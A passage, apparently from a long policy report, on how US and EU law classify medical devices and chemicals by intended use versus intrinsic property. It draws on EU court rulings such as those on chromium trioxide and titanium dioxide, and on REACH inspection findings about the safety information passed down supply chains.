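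Such refusals are unusual, and FDA says it clears the vast majority of 510(k) submissions for specific uses. Some of those need clinical data.

Classing devices by intended use gives makers a reason to keep their claims vague. A firm that claims only that its tool cuts tissue can get a 510(k) clearance, while a rival that claims the same tool treats prostate cancer needs trials. Surgeons may then use either tool on the prostate. But liability, insurance payments and competition also give makers reasons to put specific uses on the label. These incentives work well only when someone outside FDA, such as an insurer, looks at the label.

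FDA also has limited power to consider uses that are not on the label during a 510(k) review. By statute, it must judge intended use from the labelling the maker proposes. If FDA finds that an unlabelled use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, it can require the labelling to include information about that use, but the device stays in the same class.

### Laboratory equipment and reagents

Some products used in medicine, such as laboratory centrifuges and solvents, are general-purpose. FDA's registration rules exempt their makers from registering and from submitting a 510(k) if trained people generally know how to use the products and the makers do not label or promote them for medical uses. Once a firm promotes its centrifuge for preparing patients' samples, the centrifuge becomes a medical device, though only in class I.

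This exemption suits products whose buyers understand them, because it depends on users being trained as well as on the maker not promoting the product for medical use. It is less well suited to ingredients sold mainly for medical use, and FDA wrote separate rules for those in 1997.

An analyte specific reagent is a component of a laboratory test, such as an antibody that binds to one protein. A laboratory can buy the reagent and develop its own test around it. The reagent's maker cannot say how well the finished test will work, because that depends on what the laboratory does.

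FDA put most of these reagents in class I and exempted them from 510(k). Some reagents used in blood-bank tests are in class II. Reagents used to test for deadly contagious conditions, such as HIV or tuberculosis, or to screen blood donors are in class III. A reagent's class therefore depends partly on the finished test, even though someone else makes that test.

FDA controls the sale of the rest. Makers may sell the reagents for diagnostic use only to test manufacturers and to laboratories qualified for highly complex testing, but may also sell them to organisations that use them for other purposes, such as forensic work or academic research. The label must state that the reagent's performance is not established, and advertisements may not make any claim about it. A laboratory that develops a test from the reagent must tell whoever ordered the test that the laboratory determined its performance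 and that FDA has not cleared or approved it.

These rules give a supplier duties without requiring it to assess uses it cannot know. But they rely heavily on the laboratory's competence, and FDA does not normally review the finished test. FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring laboratories' own tests under device regulation, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

### The EU's classes and Rule 11

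The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. It defines intended purpose as the use for which the device is intended according to the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Unlike the American rule, this definition does not include the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. EU judges have had to decide how far the maker's own description determines the intended purpose.

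The regulation's 22 rules classify a device by its intended purpose, based on factors such as how long it stays in the body, whether it delivers energy and which organs it touches. If several rules fit, the strictest applies. A device not mainly for one part of the body takes the class of the most critical use its maker specifies. One dangerous use therefore raises the tier for the whole device, as it did for the solvent sorted by its own properties, but only if the maker specifies that use.

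Makers of class I devices mostly certify their own products. From class IIa upwards, they need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to check devices. If a device contains AI, the need for this outside check normally also puts the AI in the high-risk tier of the EU's AI Act, as Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* explains.

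Rule 11 covers software:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for diagnosis or treatment decisions | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring the body's processes | IIa |
| The same, for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
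| Everything else | I |

Read literally, the rule could put a lot of software in class III. An app that helps a family doctor decide whether to refer a patient with a mole to a specialist could fall there, because a missed melanoma can kill. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group softens the rule by making the class also depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences decisions about care.

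Rule 11 classes software that informs medical decisions by what is at stake in the decision, whereas other scales also depend on whether a person or the software makes it. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, distinguish software that predicts, software that recommends and software that decides on its own. The last kind typically has the highest inherent risk, and their example is an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose. Rule 22 of the device regulation puts such pumps in class III.

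The EU also has a stronger rule than the US for people who change a product's purpose. Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the maker's obligations. A distributor that relabels a sleep-monitoring device for use in patients with heart failure, for example, needs its own clinical evidence and probably its own certificate. That is a much heavier burden than REACH puts on a downstream user with an unsupported use. Article 16 exempts anyone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. Hospitals that make devices for their own patients have separate, lighter duties.

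### The proposed EU revision

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen parts of the device regulation. The proposal would ease classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year cycles for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Some products, including software, could move to a lower class, so fewer apps would need review by a notified body.

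In its July statement *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of the improvements in a draft report on the proposal by the European Parliament's public health committee. The committee later approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

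The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed parts of it in its press release *Medizinprodukte* but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI would create safety gaps. Some of the association's members earn money from those checks, which is a reason for caution about the warning but does not make it wrong. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text, and the current Rule 11 applies until they do.

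### Off-label use

Device law in both places governs makers much more than doctors. The US statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. G2 Intelligence notes that FDA has long declined to regulate off-label use in the care of an individual patient. The device's maker, however, may not promote such a use without authorisation.

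The EU regulation leaves off-label use by doctors mainly to national law and professional liability. It bars makers from suggesting uses outside the intended purpose. It also requires them to look for systematic off-label use as part of their follow-up plans, to check that the stated purpose is still correct. This at least gives makers a reason to learn how people use their products.

Off-label use may be the only option a doctor can offer patients with a rare disease or in a small group, such as newborns, because a company may never recover the cost of a trial for them. But it also means that a device's class can reflect a use that few people make of it, as with stents that FDA cleared for bile ducts and doctors put into arteries. Surgeons generally don't have to notify FDA when they depart from a device's label, whereas a coating firm has to notify ECHA when it departs from its supplier's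 exposure scenario.

### Decision-support software

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some medical software out of the definition of a device. To qualify, decision-support software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about a patient's care.
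4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) confirms that device policies still apply to software for patients or their carers if it meets the definition of a device. A product that advises doctors may therefore escape regulation while one that gives patients the same advice does not. This distinction matters for chatbots that give medical advice.

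FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the 2026 version, FDA does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or changed its interpretation of the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA can therefore withdraw this leniency later.

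In one of FDA's examples, the agency will not regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA must review it before sale. The software also falls under FDA's oversight if it uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must look to avoid review. Although they write for a law firm's blog aimed at the industry, they question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

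In the EU, the same heart-risk software would generally fall in class IIa or higher under Rule 11, because a doctor uses its output to make treatment decisions. A developer could therefore sell it in the US without any review but would need a notified body's certificate to sell it in the EU.

### Wellness products

Under the Cures Act, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is also not a device. FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for other low-risk wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) gives a relaxation app with no disease claim as an example of the first group. A product that claims exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure can fall in the second group, and FDA could start enforcing device rules for it without a new law.

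Whether a blood pressure wristband is regulated as a medical device can depend on what its maker claims. FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, because it considered measuring blood pressure "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. FDA reversed that position in January 2026. Under its *General Wellness* (2026), a wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse can be a wellness product if the maker has validated its readings and makes no medical claim.

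The wristband is allowed to suggest that the wearer see a health professional, but not to call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be told to seek advice but not why.

A wellness claim does not bring every product under FDA's wellness policy, because FDA also looks at the technology. A laser marketed as making users more confident by rejuvenating their skin is outside the policy because it can burn skin and eyes. A glucose sensor for people without diabetes is also outside it if its tiny needles pierce the skin, even though its maker tells diabetics not to use it. This check limits how far a maker can lower a product's tier by wording its label carefully. It covers physical dangers better than misleading information, because a wristband can wrongly reassure someone with dangerous blood pressure even if its technology is physically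 harmless.

The guidance does not specifically address AI, and the Congressional Research Service lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status is unclear. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Over the coming year it plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and to draft advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

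## Court rulings on vague uses and use-dependent hazards

Companies write most of the use descriptions that chemicals and device law depend on, and regulators often accept them. Courts examine the wording only when someone sues. In the EU, companies and member states usually challenge the Commission or ECHA in the General Court, and the losing side can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

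### Lead pigments that other paints could replace

Lead chromates are bright, durable yellow and red pigments that manufacturers put in paint for bridges, cranes and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction, so since May 2015 companies have needed an authorisation to sell or use two of them. DCC Maastricht, a supplier, applied for six uses of each. In September 2016 the Commission authorised all six, but only for users who needed a level of performance, such as in colour or weather resistance, that only these pigments could achieve.

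Sweden challenged the decision. Two member states and Norway had already told the Commission that nobody on their territory used the pigments in yellow road paint, and one of those states had banned this use 20 years earlier. The General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that result in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The judges found that the condition was "not a true restriction" because it repeated REACH's existing requirement that no suitable alternative exist. The Commission had also told customers to report on alternatives by June 2017, months after it had authorised their uses, which the judges took as a sign that it had not finished checking for them.

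The Commission complained that the General Court had required certainty, which no scientific assessment can give. The Court of Justice disagreed with that reading. It said the Commission may authorise a use if the remaining doubts are negligible, provided the Commission has first examined enough reliable information. The Commission also said it had not accepted any loss of performance from a substitute. The Court replied that such a test would be unlawful because it would block the replacement that REACH is meant to encourage.

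REACH lets a company that applied in time keep selling until the Commission decides on its application. Immediate annulment would therefore have left the pigments on the market and removed the authorisation's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. The General Court had believed that it would take the pigments off the market. To avoid losing the limits, the Court of Justice kept the unlawful authorisation in effect until the Commission made a new decision.

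### One application for 1,590 plating sites

Chromium trioxide gives metal parts a hard, corrosion-resistant surface. It is a proven human carcinogen with no known safe level, and since September 2017 companies have needed an authorisation to use it. In 2015 the chemical company Lanxess and other suppliers applied for one on behalf of their whole supply chain. Their application grouped the uses into six categories, including "functional chrome plating", which covers parts as different as printing rollers and piston rods.

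The European Parliament objected in 2019 that the descriptions were too generic. The Commission set aside one category, functional plating with a decorative character, and narrowed three others to cases where the customer needed at least one "key functionality" of the substance. It authorised the rest in December 2020, and Parliament sued. On 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for Parliament in case C-144/21. The judgment, reproduced with a commentary in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), found two faults.

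The applicants had limited data on workers' exposure. They estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU did functional chrome plating, but their measurements came from 23 companies. For the two surface-treatment categories, with an estimated 374 and 515 sites, the data came from 11 companies, mostly in western Europe. Plating shops differ in their buildings, part sizes, degree of automation and the extraction above the baths, and the applicants had not linked the measurements to those conditions. ECHA's risk committee refused to endorse the applicants' proposed exposure level of 2 micrograms per cubic metre as safe.

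The Commission replied that nobody could expect measurements from more than 1,500 sites. The Court accepted that a supplier may apply for its whole supply chain without measuring every workshop, but it still required representative data. If having many sites excused weak evidence, the broadest applications would face the least demanding test. The Commission also could not fix the problem by ordering the companies to collect the missing data later.

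The other fault was in the key functionalities. The decision listed six for functional chrome plating, including hardness, wear resistance and corrosion resistance, twelve for surface treatment in aerospace and sixteen for surface treatment in other industries. Parliament argued that these lists covered every function chromium trioxide has in those uses, and the Commission did not contest this. The decision also did not say what level of each function a use required. Suppose a printer needs rollers with a hardness of 500 on some scale, chrome plating reaches 900 and a safer coating reaches 600. The safer coating is good enough, but the printer can truthfully state that it needs hardness, so the authorisation covers its use of chromium trioxide. The Court held that the Commission had in practice left customers to set the required performance, and so to decide whether an alternative existed.

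The Commission warned that separate assessments for each customer or product could number in the thousands or even millions and overwhelm ECHA. The Court answered that limited capacity does not permit a less thorough assessment of a substance of very high concern. That reading of the statute is sound, but it did not reduce the workload.

### What a use description now has to contain

The European Commission set out its understanding of the ruling in *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025). An applicant must describe a use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison with alternatives. It must also justify each function and the level of performance it needs from the substance. If a site has no measurements, the application must show that conditions there are similar enough to those at the measured sites.

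Applicants can group products that need similar performance instead of assessing each one, if an inspector could tell which group a given product belongs to. The Commission advises against phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors", which had been common. The title of ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Chromium trioxide* (2022) refers to components "with diverse geometries and dimensions" for "demanding industry sectors". A European Commission decision text drafted after September 2025 lists mesh baskets, printing cylinders, rollers and valves, but keeps some breadth by adding "other industrial applications" that meet a definition of large-scale installations.

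An applicant that argues its customers insist on chrome must also show that it explained the reasons for substitution to them and still could not accommodate a weaker coating.

The annulled authorisation stayed in effect for one year to protect workers while the Commission reconsidered, but the year ended on 20 April 2024 without a new decision. Since then, the companies covered by the original application have been allowed to keep using chromium trioxide under the transitional rule, and the conditions and monitoring in the annulled decision no longer bind them. Parliament's win therefore left platers with less legal protection than before, at least for a time, although the Commission noted that the authorisation holder in a similar case had voluntarily kept up some of the measures. The Commission's question-and-answer paper *Functional chrome plating with decorative character* records that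 the Commission had also still not decided on the use it set aside in 2019, although ECHA's socio-economic committee had found the applicants' substitution plan not credible in 2021.

### How common the fault was

ChemSec and ClientEarth, another campaign group, wrote to the responsible commissioner that an authorisation the Court had struck down was "the tip of the iceberg", according to ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*. The court record cannot confirm or refute that. ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) describes the lead chromate case as the first in which the Court of Justice examined whether an authorisation was lawful. By then, REACH had been in force for more than 13 years. If nobody challenges an authorisation within two months, it is presumed lawful, however vague its wording.

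The Commission's own review after the 2023 ruling provides better evidence. The Commission checked all pending applications and found that 12 fell short, mostly because they did not justify the function or the level of performance. The paper does not give the total number reviewed, so the failure rate is unclear, but the fault went well beyond the two cases that reached judgment.

### From permission to limit values

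The authorisation system was already struggling when the ruling required more detail in each application. By 2025, according to the Commission, applications far exceeded the system's capacity. The Commission has since turned to restriction, which sets one rule for everybody instead of a permit for each applicant.

According to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Advances REACH Restriction Proposal for Certain Chromium(VI) Substances*, ECHA widened its proposed restriction in May 2024 at the Commission's request. Chromium(VI) is the form of the metal found in chromium trioxide and related compounds. The proposal also covers barium chromate, which doesn't currently need authorisation, so that companies cannot avoid the restriction by switching to it.

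ECHA's proposed options rely on limit values, including limits on emissions to the environment. Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of Chromium VI substances* predicts that the emission limits will be hardest for companies that use large volumes. Under authorisation, the Commission had to know whether a roller needs chrome, whereas an inspector enforcing a limit needs to know how much chromium is in the workshop air. A company can therefore meet the limit without proving that its product is necessary. However, a company that meets the limit has less reason to look for a substitute.

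ECHA's socio-economic committee agreed a draft opinion covering thirteen compounds, and the public could comment on it from 17 June to 17 August 2026 (EU Chemicals Platform, *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium*, 2026). The space industry's association, Eurospace (2026), supported replacing authorisation with something more predictable but warned against "prohibitive limit values". In December ECHA published its committees' opinions, which support an EU-wide restriction (Szombathy, *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal*, 2026). Chromium trioxide remains under authorisation until the Commission and the member states adopt the restriction.

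### Titanium dioxide and the size of a particle

Sorting substances by their properties avoids arguments about what customers need, but it assumes that a hazard belongs to the substance itself. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, was a test of that assumption because the concern was about breathing it in as fine dust.

France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify the pigment titanium dioxide as a carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee supported a lower category, "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019. The classification covered only powder containing at least 1% particles 10 micrometres across or smaller, which can travel deep into the airways. Producers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in November 2022.

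The first was about a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. If an animal inhales more dust than its lungs can clear, tumours may result from the overload and be weak evidence about lower doses. The risk committee therefore had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs, which is its mass divided by its density. It used the density of solid titanium dioxide particles, but fine particles clump together with air between them. If a clump is half air, the same mass takes up twice the space, and the overload is worse than the committee calculated. The General Court held that the Commission, in following the committee, had made a manifest error about how far it could rely on the study.

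The second ground was that titanium dioxide lacks the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer that EU classification law (CLP) requires. The General Court reasoned that the substance causes harm only as particles of a certain size, in a certain state and in quantities that overwhelm the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the General Court's decision, according to Mondaq's *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*. The Nanotechnology Industries Association summarised the reasoning as being that the Commission, guided by the risk committee, is responsible for interpreting the data where the science is uncertain.

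The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, on a narrow basis. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself which density was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But the General Court was right that the committee had failed to take all relevant factors into account, and that was enough to annul the classification. The judges did not examine the General Court's second ground, since it had been added only for completeness.

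The classification therefore no longer applies, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed that December. Suppliers must still classify the powder themselves on the available evidence, as they do for any substance without an EU-wide classification.

Whether a hazard can be "intrinsic" when it depends on form and dose remains open. The General Court's reading has some appeal, because dust in general can overload a lung, and it seems strange to label only one powder for it. But CLP requires suppliers to assess a substance in the forms in which they sell it and can expect it to be used, and many hazards depend on form. Asbestos, for example, is dangerous because its fibres are thin enough to inhale. If a later court adopted the General Court's view, classification by properties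 would miss some dangers of this kind, and regulators would have to rely on workplace exposure limits instead.

### Acrylamide, listed by property and exempt by use

Acrylamide causes cancer and genetic damage. Factories mostly use it as an intermediate, turning it into polyacrylamide, which water companies use to clear dirt from water. In 2010 ECHA put acrylamide on the candidate list, the first step towards authorisation under REACH. A group of polyacrylamide producers argued that ECHA had no right to do this, because REACH exempts isolated intermediates from authorisation.

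In October 2017 the Court of Justice rejected an appeal against ECHA's listing of acrylamide (case C-650/15 P). ECHA lists a substance for its intrinsic properties, whereas whether it is an intermediate depends on how it is used. Acrylamide is an intermediate when a plant makes polymers from it, but not when contractors inject it into the ground to seal tunnels, as they once did. An exemption for one use therefore does not keep the substance off the list.

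The listing left the producers' intermediate use outside authorisation, so the ruling changed little in their plants. They still had an interest in the case, because being listed can put off customers and investors. The EU dealt with the tunnels separately, through a restriction that has barred acrylamide from grouting since November 2012. This is the only chemicals case here in which the categories held up, because the law decided whether the substance was hazardous enough to list separately from which of its uses to restrict.

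### A brain recorder sold for research

Device law has the opposite problem, because a product's properties alone may not bring it into any class. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical activity in the human brain. A German competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use, and that the system was not a medical device just because someone could convert it into a diagnostic tool.

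Case C-219/11 concerned a device that records brain activity. The EU directive then in force defined medical devices to include products for investigating "a physiological process", but in November 2012 the Court of Justice held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The judges noted that makers of sports equipment that measures bodily functions would otherwise need certificates with no medical reason for them.

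The ruling put ActiveTwo outside the device classes, provided BioSemi's account of its purpose was accurate. The rule is sensible for a heart-rate strap, but for a recorder technically able to help in diagnosis, it relies heavily on what the maker states. EU lawmakers kept the principle in the 2017 device regulation, which refers to "specific medical purposes" in its definition, but they also extended the regulation to a list of products without one. The list includes equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, but not equipment that only records from the brain.

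### Software with a medical module

Philips sold hospitals intensive care and anaesthesia software that, among other things, warned doctors about drug interactions and excessive doses. The software carried the EU's CE mark as a medical device, but France also required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged the French decree.

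In December 2017, the Court of Justice held in case C-329/16 that software can be a medical device even if it never acts on the body. A function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses has a medical purpose, so the software is a device with respect to that function. France could not require its own certificate on top of the CE mark. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a device.

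When a program mixes medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones fall under device law, and the maker has to identify them. A hospital's billing module does not become a medical device just because it sits beside a dosing module. Under the EU's classification rules, by contrast, a device takes the class of its most critical specified use. The module-by-module approach worked for Philips's program because a function that checks doses can be separated from one that files records. It would be much harder to apply to a product in which a single component does everything.

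### Laboratory tests in the United States

In the 2025 American case, no one disputed that laboratories' own tests are used to diagnose disease. FDA had long claimed the power to regulate these tests as devices but had mostly chosen not to use it. In May 2024 it adopted a rule to phase out that leniency over four years, and laboratory associations sued.

On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule. The statute defines a device with a list of physical things, such as an instrument, a machine or an "in vitro reagent", followed by "other similar or related article". The judge held that a test which a laboratory designs and performs is a professional service, even though its staff use devices to carry it out. Congress had also passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988, and in the judge's view such tests belonged under that law.

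That law covers laboratory quality and the accuracy of measurements. It does not require a regulator to confirm, before a test is offered, that the result tells a doctor anything useful about the patient's disease. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulation. A laboratory can therefore offer its own cancer test without FDA review, although a company that sells a kit to test for the same cancer needs to satisfy FDA.

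## What inspections found about safety information passed down the supply chain

The court cases concerned permits for a few very hazardous substances. The exposure scenarios that come with an ordinary registration are rarely litigated, so the evidence on them comes from inspectors and a few surveys.

REACH depends on suppliers being able to describe safe conditions for uses they mostly never see, and on downstream users following them. EU law now relies in a similar way on the documentation that providers of AI models give to developers. In a workshop, this works only if the described conditions are right, the document arrives and somebody acts on it. Inspectors have mostly checked whether the document arrives.

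### The 2017 inspections

National authorities enforce REACH and coordinate their work through a Forum at ECHA. In 2017 the Forum ran REF-5, a project on exposure scenarios. Inspectors visited 898 companies in 29 countries and checked up to five substances at each, according to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018). Many of the substances were common industrial chemicals such as caustic soda, ethanol and sulphuric acid.

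The inspectors checked 302 companies as registrants, 270 as firms that mix or distribute chemicals, and 519 as users. Some companies had more than one role. The number of answers varies by question because some questions were optional and some did not apply to every company.

| Problem | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier had not passed on exposure scenarios | 7% | 455 |
| Supplier had not translated the data sheet for customers in another country | 12% | 297 |
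| Advice on protecting workers differed between the data sheet and its scenarios | 10% | 257 |
| User had received no data sheet with exposure scenarios | 24% | 519 |
| User worked outside the conditions in the scenario | 10% | 364 |

Inspectors recorded at least one infringement at 163 companies, or 18%. (The report's summary gives 168.) The rate was 31% in wholesale and retail, 20% among makers of chemicals and related products, and 8% among makers of metal, electrical and other goods. The last group's rate may be lower partly because firms that only use chemicals have fewer duties than firms that sell them.

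The 18% rate describes only the companies inspected. Each country decided how many firms to inspect and which ones. Poland inspected 149 and Germany 126, while Slovenia inspected 64, more than France and Italy did, and the United Kingdom inspected one. ECHA warns that the results do not necessarily represent the market. The rate also depends strongly on which rules inspectors check. In an earlier project, in 2011 and 2012, inspectors found that 67% of 1,181 companies had broken at least one provision of REACH or of the classification law CLP, according to ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*. The two projects checked different duties, so the lower rate five years later does not show that compliance improved.

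REF-5 inspectors checked whether information was present and internally consistent, but not whether it was correct or useful. A scenario that told workers to wear gloves passed even if the gloves were the wrong kind.

In one of the project's best results, exposure scenarios matched the supplier's own chemical safety report in 92% of the cases where inspectors compared the two. But of the 190 safety reports that inspectors checked for copying, 63% had scenarios that the supplier had pasted unchanged into the data sheet. A copied scenario always matches, so the 92% partly reflects how often suppliers copy.

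Copying scenarios is harmless if the originals are good and readers can find the ones they need, but 77% of suppliers sent the same set to every customer. A third of these sets contained more than ten scenarios, and a few had more than fifty. About a third of the sets with several scenarios had no table of contents. The coating firm in ECHA's example, which had to work out whether its supplier had covered indoor work, might first have had to read scenarios for a dozen trades unrelated to steel.

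### Faults in the scenarios themselves

Checking quality was outside the inspectors' remit, but ECHA staff found serious, recurring faults while helping them prepare. The staff reviewed 50 chemical safety reports covering 42 substances and examined 82 exposure scenarios. Some reports had exposure estimates that were wrong or did not match the protective measures listed with them. Some companies had used computer models outside the conditions they were built for. Others had not updated their reports after the EU changed a substance's classification, or had left out the exposure assessment altogether.

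An error of this kind can change whether a use is judged safe. Suppose a supplier estimates exposure with a model designed for liquids at room temperature, but the customer heats the liquid in an open bath. The model gives 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air against a safe level of 50, a ratio of 0.2. If the true exposure is 60, the ratio is 1.2 and exposure exceeds the safe level. The data sheet would still have passed the REF-5 inspection, because it included conditions of use that matched the safety report.

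Many inspectors raised complaints of their own at a workshop in Helsinki in September 2017. Some scenarios came only in English or in a poor translation, and some data sheets gave one safe level in the main text and another in the annex. The standard phrases were often too vague to follow. Suppliers also wrote conditions that a customer could not verify, such as extraction that cuts exposure by a stated percentage. A customer cannot tell whether a fan removes 80% of the vapour without measuring the air with and without it. Inspectors also reported that following some scenarios would have meant breaking workplace safety law.

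Fifty reports are a small sample, and ECHA selected them to support the inspections, so they can't establish a failure rate for the whole register. But they undermine the reassuring interpretation of the 18%.

In 2024 BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, published a comparison of safety reports with the data sheets that suppliers had sent out. Many of both fell short of the legal requirements. Krause, Stoesser and colleagues summarise the comparison in *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure* (2025), a study for the German Environment Agency. Data sheets had faults even where the safety report complied, and sometimes their classification differed from the one in the registration dossier. In other cases a poor safety report had a much better data sheet. So mistakes arise in preparing both documents, and some suppliers evidently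 correct the safety information they send to customers without correcting the report.

### What reaches the workshop

Of the 519 firms that REF-5 inspectors checked as users, 76% had received data sheets with exposure scenarios. Of these, 98% said the scenarios fitted their use. Three-quarters had put the conditions into practice unchanged, and the others had used scaling. Inspectors found 10% working outside the conditions. Combining these figures gives about 68 of every 100 users who had a scenario and kept within it. This is a rough estimate because the questions had different numbers of answers, and it includes firms that followed a bad scenario.

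Of the firms without scenarios, 92% had not asked their supplier why. Nearly all had an ordinary data sheet and may have thought nothing was missing.

A firm that uses a chemical outside its supplier's conditions can write its own chemical safety report. Inspectors found roughly 36 firms in that position, and one had written a report. The others were not all breaking the law, because REACH gives them other options, but the duty achieves little of what the law intends when so few firms carry it out.

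Information also passed poorly from customers back to suppliers. Among firms that mix or distribute chemicals, 43% had come across a use that their supplier's data sheet did not cover, and 70% of those that answered a follow-up question had not told the supplier. REACH gives firms the right to report such uses but does not require it, and when firms did not report them, suppliers remained unaware of them.

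Many of these firms found gaps, yet 98% of end users found none. The data fit two explanations. End users may find fewer gaps because each sees only its own uses, while a mixer sees those of hundreds of customers. Or end users may have told inspectors what they thought the inspectors wanted to hear.

Suppliers did seem to respond when customers gave them feedback. When mixers and distributors thought that a recommended protective measure was wrong or unnecessary, nearly all told their supplier, and 89% of the suppliers replied. Of the firms that said whether they had received an updated data sheet, 92% had. These percentages come from only about 45 cases.

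### Why end users don't know the term

*Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments* (Otten, Marquart and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Dutch research institute TNO, looked into the reasons. The researchers interviewed 21 people at downstream companies, two trade associations and two registrants about 37 REACH documents. The study followed six cases, in companies from fewer than ten employees to more than a thousand. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies and held three workshops with 25 participants from ten European countries.

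Inspectors concluded that end users are barely aware of exposure scenarios. This is partly because end users tend to buy mixtures, such as paints and cleaning products, for which REACH does not require an exposure scenario. The supplier must still pass on the relevant safety information but may put it in the main text of the data sheet, as 78% of the firms that made mixtures did in REF-5. A painter can therefore follow the right conditions of use without having seen an exposure scenario.

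Other reasons reflect worse on the system. People who did see the scenarios generally found them too long and complex. Updated data sheets did not always reach companies further down the chain, or even other parts of the same large company. Awareness of REACH fell with each step away from the manufacturer, and was lower in small firms and less technically sophisticated ones. Companies along the chain tended to blame each other for the failures, which made each feel less responsible. In practice, end users also did not distinguish between REACH, the labelling rules and workplace safety law. That seems reasonable, since they have one workshop to keep safe, but it means their attention is divided between the data sheet and several other sets of instructions.

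Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, paid for the study and coordinated the team that monitored it. The recommendation for shorter, simpler documents suits Cefic's members, who have to write them, but the finding that companies blame each other does not. Inspectors with no stake in the matter had already complained about vague phrases in the scenarios. Six Dutch cases can show how the information gets lost, but not how often. Workshop participants from other countries recognised the problems, though people who attend a workshop on chemical safety communication probably think about it more than most.

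TNO's point about mixtures also shows a gap in REF-5, which covered data sheets for substances but not for mixtures, the products that end users tend to buy. Inspectors said informally that data sheets for mixtures were poor, lacked required information or did not cover the customer's use.

### One chemical, 302 letters and nine answers

The German Environment Agency followed a single substance from maker to user to find out how much of the advice on limiting its release was passed on. It chose D4 (octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane), which manufacturers use to make silicones. D4 persists in the environment, builds up in living things and is toxic, and has been on REACH's candidate list since 2018. A company that makes or imports it must minimise releases and recommend ways for its customers to do the same.

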